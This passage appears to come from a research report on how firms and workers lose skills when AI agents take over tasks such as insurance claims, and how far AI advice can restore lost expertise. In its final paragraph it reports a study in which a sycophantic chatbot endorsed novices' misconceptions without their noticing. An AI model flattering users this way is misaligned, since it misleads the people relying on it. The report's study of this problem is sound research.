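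Kleiner and colleagues also examined strikes at both manufacturers. According to Clement, costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then quickly returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had filled in on the production line, so the organization kept people who knew the work and were still doing it.

Strikes are a weak test of slow forgetting, though. Lockheed's strike lasted three months, and Benkard's figures imply that three months without production would raise hours per plane by only about 8%. Lockheed was also building few planes at the time. With a monthly retention rate of 0.75 and an 80% learning curve, the increase would be about 32%. The strikes are therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates of forgetting but hardly contradict Benkard's.

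In *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, Watkins re-examined data on land-based weapons and could not confirm that knowledge depreciates. He recommended that defence buyers keep using the ordinary learning curve. However, military contracts usually call for a fixed number of identical items on a regular schedule, and forgetting is hardest to detect under those conditions. The manufacturers may have retained everything they learned, or they may never have been idle long enough to forget much.

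The study closest to office work is *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, which uses seven years of project data from an architecture and engineering firm. The firm became more productive with experience, at an increasing rate, and there was "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". This is encouraging for an insurer, which also produces documents and has files on difficult claims that someone can reread. But the study covers only one firm, which continued its projects throughout. The data show that old experience remained useful to people who were still practising, but not how much would have been left if they had all stopped.

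### Staff who leave and staff who stop practising

A firm-wide retention rate combines two losses. Experienced people leave, and those who stay get worse at tasks they rarely do. Only data on individual workers can separate them. Two firms that each replace one employee have the same staff turnover, even if one loses a veteran and the other a recent recruit. This may be why earlier studies, which could only use hiring and departure rates, produced conflicting results on whether turnover matters.

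In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) calculated the experience of each paramedic on ambulance crews in Mississippi from about 613,000 calls to accidents and assaults between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance in the last five of those years by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is close and available, so experienced paramedics don't systematically get the easier patients. David and Brachet also controlled for the injury, the treatment, the patient and the time of day.

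At the level of the firm, about 70% of experience lasted from one quarter to the next, which leaves about a quarter of it after a year. They then let the experience of current and former employees fade at different rates:

| Whose experience | Share left after a quarter | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All employees, past and present | 70% | 24% |
| Those still at the firm | 77% | 35% |
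| Those who have left | 37% | 2% |

Turnover accounted for an estimated 62% of the forgetting, and the decline of individual skill for about 38%. A gap in practice also had a small immediate effect. Each additional day since a paramedic's last such call made the next one about a second longer.

The two losses need different remedies, which can conflict. Better pay and working conditions persuade people to stay, while refresher training and regular practice keep them competent. David and Brachet note that flexible schedules might reduce turnover but that strict ones could prevent long gaps between calls. An insurer could face a similar choice if its best adjusters would rather supervise agents than spend one day a week on ordinary claims.

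A firm that replaces people with agents can incur both losses at once. Suppose the invented claims department from earlier had 150 people when its agents arrived. At the ambulance rates, it would have 35% of its experience left after a year if it kept everyone but gave them no claims to handle, and less than 4% if it kept only eight people. The true rates for claims work are unknown, and eight people who review agents' decisions all day would keep some practice. But if turnover matters anywhere near as much as it did in Mississippi, letting people go harms execution capacity more than no longer giving them claims.

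The OECD working paper *Defining and Measuring Investment in Organisational Capital* uses US data on job tenure and turnover to estimate how fast organizational capital, roughly the value of a firm's ways of working, depreciates. Most of the estimates are between 10% and 25% a year, which would leave far more after a year than the ambulance companies kept. But the estimates are not based on measured performance, and they describe firms in normal times, so they don't cover a department that dismisses most of its staff in one year.

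### Two idle years

Suppose a firm on an 80% learning curve (b ≈ 0.32) stops doing a task for 24 months and then restarts. Its stock of experience shrinks to λ^24 of what it was, so unit cost at restart is the old cost multiplied by λ^(−24b).

| Monthly retention rate (λ) | Experience left after 24 months | Unit cost at restart | Published estimate it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | Unchanged | The architecture and engineering firm; the lowest reading of Thompson |
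| 0.96 | 38% | 37% higher | Benkard, L-1011 |
| 0.89 | 6% | 2.5 times as high | David and Brachet, 0.70 a quarter |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | About nine times as high | The fast end of the original Liberty ship range |

In the claims department, 75 people with AI advice could handle the daily 600 claims if they were in practice. At a retention rate of 0.96, the department would need about 103 people on the first day back. At 0.75 it would need nearly 700, about nine times as many as if they were in practice, which seems implausible. Lockheed's first plane took only about six times as much labour as its best one, so a ninefold increase would have left the company much less productive than when it started. The formula puts no limit on how far productivity can fall, so it probably overstates the damage when λ is low and the pause is long.

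Slow and fast forgetting differ not only in the initial cost but also in how quickly unit cost falls after a restart. Suppose the firm had produced at a steady rate for years before it stopped, and restarts with its old number of staff, who complete as much as they can. In the first month, they manage about a ninth of normal output at a retention rate of 0.75, and almost three-quarters at 0.96. But after six months, unit cost is a little more than a quarter above its old level in both cases. After a year, it is only 7% above at 0.75, but still 22% above at 0.96.

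A firm with a low retention rate was always relying on its past few months of experience, so a few months of work restore most of what it had. If agents disappear overnight, fast forgetting is still disastrous, because customers need their claims handled this month. But if the firm has two years to prepare for a return to human work, slow forgetting may require more labor in total, since the extra hours persist.

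The table also applies one learning curve to retention rates from quite different kinds of work. Forgetting hurts a firm more when experience had helped it more. Benkard estimated b at 0.63 for the L-1011, about twice the value in the example. With that b, 24 idle months at a retention rate of 0.96 would raise labour per plane by 85%.

For paramedics the adjustment goes the other way. They forget much faster than Lockheed did, but doubling a paramedic's experience shortens the trip to hospital by only about 2.5%. David and Brachet's estimates for individuals imply that calls would take about 11% longer, or roughly four minutes, after a paramedic spent two years away. This is only a calculation, because nobody in their data took such a break and was measured this way on returning. Four minutes could matter a great deal to a badly injured patient, but an ambulance service would still be able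 to operate. To estimate its own exposure, an insurer therefore needs to know how much faster and better its experienced adjusters are, as well as how quickly they forget.

The work may also have changed during the pause. Suppose the insurer has rewritten its policies and fraud checks, so that only 70% of what its people remember still applies, as with the new L-1011 model. With a retention rate of 0.96 and an 80% learning curve, cost at restart would then rise by 53% instead of 37%. Losing experienced staff can also do less harm when technology changes, as David and Brachet point out, because some of what they knew was becoming obsolete anyway.

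### From slow production to work done by agents

Most of these organizations slowed down or paused while keeping many of their staff and the same methods. Lockheed laid people off, but those who remained kept building the plane in the same plants. None of the organizations handed the task to a machine, so applying their retention rates to a department that has relied on agents for two years is a large extrapolation. Assuming a constant monthly loss is convenient but may be wrong over a long interruption. Experience might fade slowly for a while, then disappear quickly when the last person who knows how to handle an unusual claim resigns.

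Unlike a closed shipyard, an insurer that hands claims to agents keeps doing the work. The agents' records could help it retain more of its knowledge than a firm that stopped production. But the learning curves in these studies mostly describe people who improved by repeating a task. Benkard thought repetition was the main source of learning in aircraft production, in contrast to chemical plants and semiconductor factories, where engineers improve the process itself. Records of agents' work seem more likely to preserve process improvements than an adjuster's ability to question a customer.

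The model is especially poor at estimating the value of a small reserve of practised staff. The purpose of a reserve is to keep a few people fully competent, so that they can take the hardest cases and train others. The formula can't represent this because it pools everyone's experience into total output. Suppose the department's people go on handling 2% of claims by hand while agents do the rest. With a retention rate of 0.96, unit cost at restart two years later would be 35% higher by the formula, instead of 37%. Evidence from Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas suggests that a reserve could be valuable, since their costs soon recovered after strikes during which supervisors had kept working on the line.

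An insurer could estimate its own rates from records it probably already has. Claims systems often log who handled a claim and how long it took, and adjusters have gaps in their work because of parental leave, transfers between departments, or a quiet storm season. David and Brachet's method would show how much slower people were after such gaps and how much the department lost when someone left. The insurer would also need to measure errors and allow for changes in the mix of claims. It would be best to do this before agents take over, while enough people still handle claims by hand to provide the data.

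## How fast people lose unused skills, from experiments

Production records show how much experience a firm loses, but they rarely show how quickly one person gets worse at a task she has stopped doing. Experimenters can measure this by teaching people a task, keeping them away from it for a while and testing them again. Armed forces need this research because, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out, soldiers must stay ready for some tasks that may never come up in their careers. More recently, researchers have tested how well people perform without AI after working with it.

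### Skills that people stop using

In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) studied how interruptions in production affect workers. He paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus. Each returned at an assigned time, up to 114 days later, and worked on it for about four more hours.

Bailey defined forgetting as the total extra time a person took on the first four attempts after the break, compared with what the learning curve would have predicted without a break. Among the 31 people with usable data, the time per unit a person had learned to save and the length of the break together explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Fast learners did not seem to forget faster than slow ones. People were also poor judges of what they still remembered, so an adjuster's confidence that she could still handle a burglary claim is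 weak evidence that she can.

Bailey concluded from earlier psychological research that people forget a lot of a procedural task, such as operating a computer, but may forget almost nothing of a continuous-control task, such as riding a bicycle. Claims handling is much more like operating a computer.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results, most from laboratory studies. It expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between individuals. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person does worse than about 84% of the group did right after training.

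| Time without practice | Average change, in standard deviations | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | About 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

People who waited one to three months had lost less than people who waited a week, presumably because each row covers different tasks and different people. The last row means that after more than a year, the average person did worse than about 90% of the group had done straight after training. Arthur and colleagues write that the average participant performed at less than 92% of the old level, but standard deviations can't be converted into a percentage of performance that way.

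Losses also varied with the task, averaging 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 standard deviation, but speed by only 0.32. An adjuster who comes back after a long break might work at close to her old pace but make more wrong decisions, and a manager who only counts claims per day would miss those errors.

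Arthur and colleagues appear to contradict Bailey on whether a fixed sequence of steps helps people retain a skill. Performance fell by 0.71 on tasks with a fixed sequence, such as preflight checks, and by 1.04 on open-ended tasks, such as tracking a moving target or solving a problem. But 85 of the 120 open-ended results came from cognitive tasks, where skill fades faster anyway, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sequence.

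The largest difference was between retest conditions. People lost 0.94 if the conditions matched those in which they had learned the task, and 2.07 if the conditions had changed. Only four results involve changed conditions, so the second number is very uncertain. Still, an adjuster whose firm has rebuilt its workflow around agents would face changed conditions, since she would return to the task with screens and forms she has never used.

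A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on procedural skills that involve movement and treats the length of the gap as continuous rather than grouping it. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture of the two.

These half-lives are probably too short for an experienced adjuster, because most people in such studies have only just learned the task. Earlier reviewers considered practice beyond first mastery the best protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found that such practice had only a small effect, but just 30 of their results gave information about it. On the other hand, deciding claims is cognitive work, and cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones.

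People seem to lose less skill after workplace training than in laboratory studies. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combines 111 results and reports an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to how long the skills went unused. In medicine, the timing depends heavily on the procedure. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review about clinicians who return after a career break, reports that defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, while skill at inserting a dialysis catheter declines only after more than a year. Most of these studies tested novices or recent graduates.

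### Why relearning is quicker

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported memorizing lists of nonsense syllables and later relearning them. Relearning a list took him about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. He saved time even on lists he could no longer recite, so a recall test would have missed some of what he retained.

The same should happen with skills at work. A returning adjuster has forgotten some steps but not others, so she has less to learn than a beginner. She will recognize some rules she couldn't have listed from memory. She also knows what a properly handled claim looks like, so she can notice her own mistakes. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people who had learned to stitch tiny tubes still had, after a year, an estimated 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their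 improvement in rated quality.

How much this helps a firm depends on which former staff it can bring back. Suppose a former adjuster returns at 60% of her normal output and improves steadily to 100% over eight weeks. The firm loses the equivalent of 1.6 weeks of her normal output. If it instead hires a recruit who starts at 20% and improves steadily to 100% over 40 weeks, it loses 16 weeks. These figures are invented, like those for the claims department in earlier sections.

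| Who returns to the work | Weeks of work lost | Cost at $2,400 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 75 former adjusters | 120 | About $0.3 million |
| 8 former adjusters and 67 recruits | 1,085 | About $2.6 million |

Even the larger sum is small compared with the $7.5 million a year the department would lose by competing with rivals who still use agents. The delay may do more harm than the expense. The department is back to normal in two months if it rehires former adjusters, but recruits need most of a year, provided someone can train them. A firm that thinks it might return to human work therefore has a reason to stay in touch with the adjusters it lets go.

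Relearning also makes forgetting hard to measure. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers need to separate the two, because people start improving as soon as the retest begins. Bailey's measure covers four attempts, so it includes some relearning.

### Pilots who supervise an autopilot

People who supervise automation still see the work, which might keep their skills fresher than complete disuse would. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

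Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

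This fits Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only after years of automated flying, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had lost. Hand-flying skills can erode too. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, kept to the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

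Aviation regulators have responded by recommending more practice. In a January 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low and to include manual flying in training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave similar advice that year. The advice is not binding, so how often pilots switch off the autopilot depends on them and their airlines.

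The advice may also exercise the wrong part of the skill. A pilot who steers by hand with the map display on is practising steering, which Casner and colleagues found mostly intact. To practise the rest, she would have to work out her position and next step herself. Likewise, an adjuster who occasionally types up a decision herself but follows the agent's plan gets little practice at deciding whom to phone. It would be better to give her only the claim and hide the agent's analysis until she has reached her own conclusion.

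### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened in Poland after doctors began using such a system on some days but not others. Their paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covers 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Each doctor had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*.

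In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. If using AI caused the drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

The study was observational, though. It compared two periods and had no group of doctors who continued without AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could explain the drop. For example, the clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

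Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Because tissue results weren't readily available, they counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
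|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, and his colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection dropped, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Deskilling might therefore fade once people go back to working without AI, which would help a firm planning that change.

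But the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it and had little to lose. Their data are also compatible with anything from a rise of about two percentage points to a drop of about five, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The inexperienced doctors had over a year of additional practice between the first and last phases and should have improved, so a flat result could mean that AI slowed their learning.

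A third study had a similar result to the Norwegian one. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that Japanese doctors' detection without AI held steady over the three years after their hospital introduced AI. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, but those who found few did not. Here too, ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill.

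It is also unclear whether the Polish doctors became less able or just less careful. Scientific American quotes the researchers as saying that exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. A firm could fix poor attention much faster than lost ability, by telling staff that nobody is checking their work and giving them more time per case.

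### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas than she used to may have lost a skill. A programmer who can't explain software she first used this morning hasn't lost one, because she never understood the software. Both would be unprepared if the AI disappeared, but the endoscopist could relearn quickly, while the programmer would have to start almost from the beginning, like the recruits in the example above.

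Most of the recent trials concern the programmer's problem. In the best known, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of the AI company Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a basic task with a programming library new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which programmers need to do when an agent's work fails.

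In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviews such trials and notes that the AI didn't save the engineers a significant amount of time either. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn more than those who handed it to the assistant. But they chose how to use the assistant, and better or more curious programmers may have chosen differently.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Each experiment took about 15 minutes. In the first two, people solved a series of fraction problems. One group had a chatbot beside the problems, preloaded with the answers, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from a US college entrance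 exam.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control | Skipped without AI: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The second version tested everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. In that version, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

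Ten minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions, so the people in the AI group probably hadn't lost a skill in the usual sense. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems themselves. Many in the AI group had only copied answers, so they had missed that warm-up, and they may also have lost patience. Their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up. An employee with a customer waiting has more reason to persist.

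### Hints and full answers

In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Those who mostly took answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. This suggests that an AI adviser would do less harm by giving hints than by giving solutions.

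But the researchers only assigned people to have the chatbot or not, and those who had it chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers. People who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which had also practised without AI. So people who ignore a chatbot must differ from the average. Differences of that size could easily account for the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers, even though all the groups did about equally well on the initial test.

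A trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) of about a thousand high school students practising mathematics offers better evidence, because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. Fan reports that students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better than others during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. This makes the design of the tool a plausible remedy, though it doesn't prove that hints are harmless.

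AI can also leave people more capable. Fan describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who had access to an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of that advantage remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had let the assistant write for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

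In a claims department, the second arrangement would have a trainee decide first and the AI comment afterward. This would be slower than reading the agent's summary, and managers may drop it when the queue grows. It could be most useful during a planned return, when agents still handle most claims and trainees have time to make mistakes.

### From one session to several years

These results can't be converted into a yearly rate of decline. If every quarter of an hour with a chatbot lowered someone's solve rate by six percentage points, as in the second fractions experiment, a person who started at 77% would be unable to solve anything after 13 sessions. Most of the effect must therefore wear off or level out. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they can't tell which.

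A few researchers have tested people after longer delays. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), which Fan also reviews, 120 students studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. This shows that a difference can last for weeks, but the students were learning new material, and one test can't show whether the gap was widening or closing. Nobody has randomly assigned experienced adjusters to stop handling claims for a year and then measured how well they could still handle them.

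These trials also test people one at a time, and Bailey left open how individual forgetting adds up in a group. Suppose five people must each do their part of a claim correctly. If each is right 95% of the time, the whole claim is handled correctly 77% of the time. That falls to 59% if each person drops to 90%, so small individual losses can produce a large one for the department. Colleagues who check each other's work would reduce the damage, provided they still know what to check.

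The longest periods of automation use that researchers have studied were in ordinary workplaces, where they can't control what else changes. For example, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system.

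## How far AI advice makes up for missing expertise

After a firm returns work from AI agents to people, they could still consult an AI adviser, so the firm may not need to restore all the expertise it has lost. A recruit who has never handled a burglary claim needs to know the steps, such as checking what the policy covers before discussing a payout. She also has to perform them, for example by questioning a customer without suggesting the answers. And she must recognize a wrong result, including a wrong recommendation from the adviser. Experiments suggest that advice can replace much of the experience needed to know the steps and some of the experience needed to perform them, but does little to help people recognize mistakes.

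### Customer support with AI suggestions

The best evidence for AI advice comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. An AI tool suggested replies in real time and linked to the company's internal documentation. Staff could copy, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

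The company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It could train only a few people at a time, so colleagues on the same team got access in different months. This let the researchers compare people who had just gained access with colleagues who were still waiting, adjusting for experience and for busy periods such as tax season. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small pilot with randomly chosen staff gave similar results.

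Access to the AI tool raised the number of problems a person solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth and people with more than a year in the job solved no more per hour than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New staff who had the tool from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level others took eight to ten months to reach.

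A department returning to human work might be staffed mostly by newcomers, so newcomers' gains from AI advice matter more here than the average gain. In the previous section's invented example, 67 recruits each took 40 weeks to reach full output, and the department lost about 1,085 weeks of work. If advice cut the 40 weeks to ten, roughly the same proportional reduction as in customer support, the loss would fall to about 280 weeks and its cost from $2.6 million to $0.7 million. This is probably optimistic, because the support staff started at about 70% of the level they later reached, whereas the example's recruits start at 20%.

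The tool also had good human examples to learn from, because its developer trained it on past conversations with the company's customers and marked those handled by top performers. An insurer has similar records if its adjusters have only just left. After agents have handled claims for five years, its recent records would show the agents' work, and its records of human work would describe old policies.

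A later experiment found smaller effects. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support staff, chosen at random, for four weeks in early 2024. All had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and staff used its text in about a fifth of chats. Those with access identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Their customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

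At Alibaba, too, weaker staff gained the most from the AI assistant. The top fifth received lower ratings, and more of their customers contacted the company again. These workers also spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, so Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted their routines. A firm that has kept a few veterans should therefore check whether they work better without the assistant.

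### When the tool went down

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the software company's tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to see whether staff had learned from it or were faster only while using it. One month after getting the tool, staff handled chats during outages hardly any faster than they had before they first used it. After three months they were faster even without the tool's suggestions, which suggests that they had absorbed some of its advice.

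Only people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved in this way. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages than before. The researchers think people learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. This could explain why copying did less harm here than in the previous section's fraction experiments, where people who copied a chatbot's answers got no such feedback. But staff chose how closely to follow the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

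The estimates from outages are also noisy. They imply that chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before the tool arrived, a larger reduction than when the tool was working. Learning alone can hardly explain that, so these chats may have been easier. The researchers' only measure of individual chats was their length, and a short chat may leave the problem unsolved.

The researchers also compared performance during outages with performance before the tool arrived, so the result concerns people who had already done the job without AI. It may not hold for a recruit who has an AI adviser from her first day. An insurer could test this by switching the adviser off for a few hours each month and checking the speed and accuracy of her decisions.

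### From knowing the steps to performing them

In customer support, a suggested reply is almost the finished work, because the employee only has to send it. In other jobs, people can know what to do and still be unable to do it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with access did far better than those who had only the internet, but they still got most answers wrong.

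Language models made less difference to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

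So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore plausibly be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

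The participants had no experienced colleague to guide them, much like recruits in a department that has lost all its experts. In a department that still has eight experienced adjusters, those adjusters can demonstrate a difficult phone call while the AI adviser explains the rules.

How much AI advice helps also depends on what people already know. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The GenAI Wall Effect* at IG, a British financial technology company. They asked employees to plan and then write an article for the company's website, and randomly gave some of them an AI tool. The employees were web analysts, who did this work regularly; marketing specialists, who did related work; and software developers and data scientists, who had little to do with it.

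Bojinov, one of the researchers, describes the results in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026). Without AI, the web analysts planned much better articles than the marketing and technology specialists, but with AI all three groups planned about equally well. AI also brought the marketing specialists up to the analysts' level in writing the article, while the technology specialists remained behind even with the same tool.

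However, the experiment had only 78 participants, 12 of them web analysts, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, a Harvard Business School article reposted by SUFE, a Chinese university. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a real difference between the analysts and the marketing specialists. The technology specialists wrote much weaker articles, and that gap is harder to attribute to the small sample.

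If the same holds in insurance, a firm short of adjusters should look first among employees in neighbouring jobs, such as those who answer customers' questions about cover. With AI advice, they could probably take over routine written decisions quickly. Interviewing a customer about a suspicious fire would take longer to learn, because even if the AI supplies the questions, the employee has to notice a hesitation and decide whether to pursue it.

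### Recognizing wrong advice

The technology specialists at IG also made some of the AI's text worse. Candelon and Bojinov report that these specialists removed persuasive passages and invitations to buy because they didn't see what these were for. The marketing specialists could judge and improve the text because they already knew what made such articles work. In an interview republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Olga Pirog, who formerly led AI transformation at IG, similarly said that the AI supplied hands-on skill the marketers lacked, but that they already knew what good content was.

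In an earlier experiment, in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors gave management consultants access to GPT-4. On a task beyond the model's abilities, using it lowered their performance by an average of 19 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan. GPT-4 is now long out of date and newer models would make fewer mistakes, but later experiments suggest that people still miss many of the mistakes that remain.

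In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Out of every 100 recommendations, participants rejected about 31, of which 21 were right and 10 were wrong. They therefore followed about 15 of the 25 wrong ones. If each question had a single right answer, participants could have been right at most 64% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

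Changing how the interface presented the advice made people more willing to follow it, but no better at telling whether it was correct. With the first version, people overrode 43.8% of the wrong recommendations and 32.2% of the right ones. With the second, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%.

Experts don't necessarily use AI advice better than novices do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices on teaching decisions, using an AI that was right 80% of the time. The novices followed its advice more readily, so they made more correct decisions overall but also more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The tutors sometimes rejected correct advice. Research summarized in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found a similar pattern in radiology, where experienced doctors were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their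 first diagnosis.

In most conditions of the tutoring experiment, people with AI did worse than the AI alone. A review of more than 100 experiments (Vaccaro et al., 2024, cited in Brynjolfsson et al.) likewise found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

How much it matters that recruits follow every AI recommendation depends on why the firm went back to human work. If its agents became too expensive but it can still afford a good AI adviser, these recruits may do well enough. If it no longer trusts AI to decide claims, they don't solve the problem, because the AI is still making the decisions. The firm then needs people who can find the AI's errors, and it probably lost those people when it cut experienced staff.

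Feedback can help people learn how far to trust an adviser. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants heard the right answer after each question and adjusted their reliance on the assistant within a few rounds. According to the paper, such prompt and clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. Insurance customers, for example, may complain when a firm wrongly rejects their claims but probably won't when it overpays them. An insurer could provide some feedback by mixing old claims with known correct outcomes into staff's work, attaching wrong recommendations to some of them, and telling staff afterwards which errors they missed.

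A chatbot can also reinforce a mistake the user has already made. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve a complex problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which tended to agree with them, or a less sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed the novices' misconceptions, while the other helped correct them and improved the novices' performance. Users typically didn't notice the sycophancy. An adjuster who suspects the wrong customer of fraud might therefore take a chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation.

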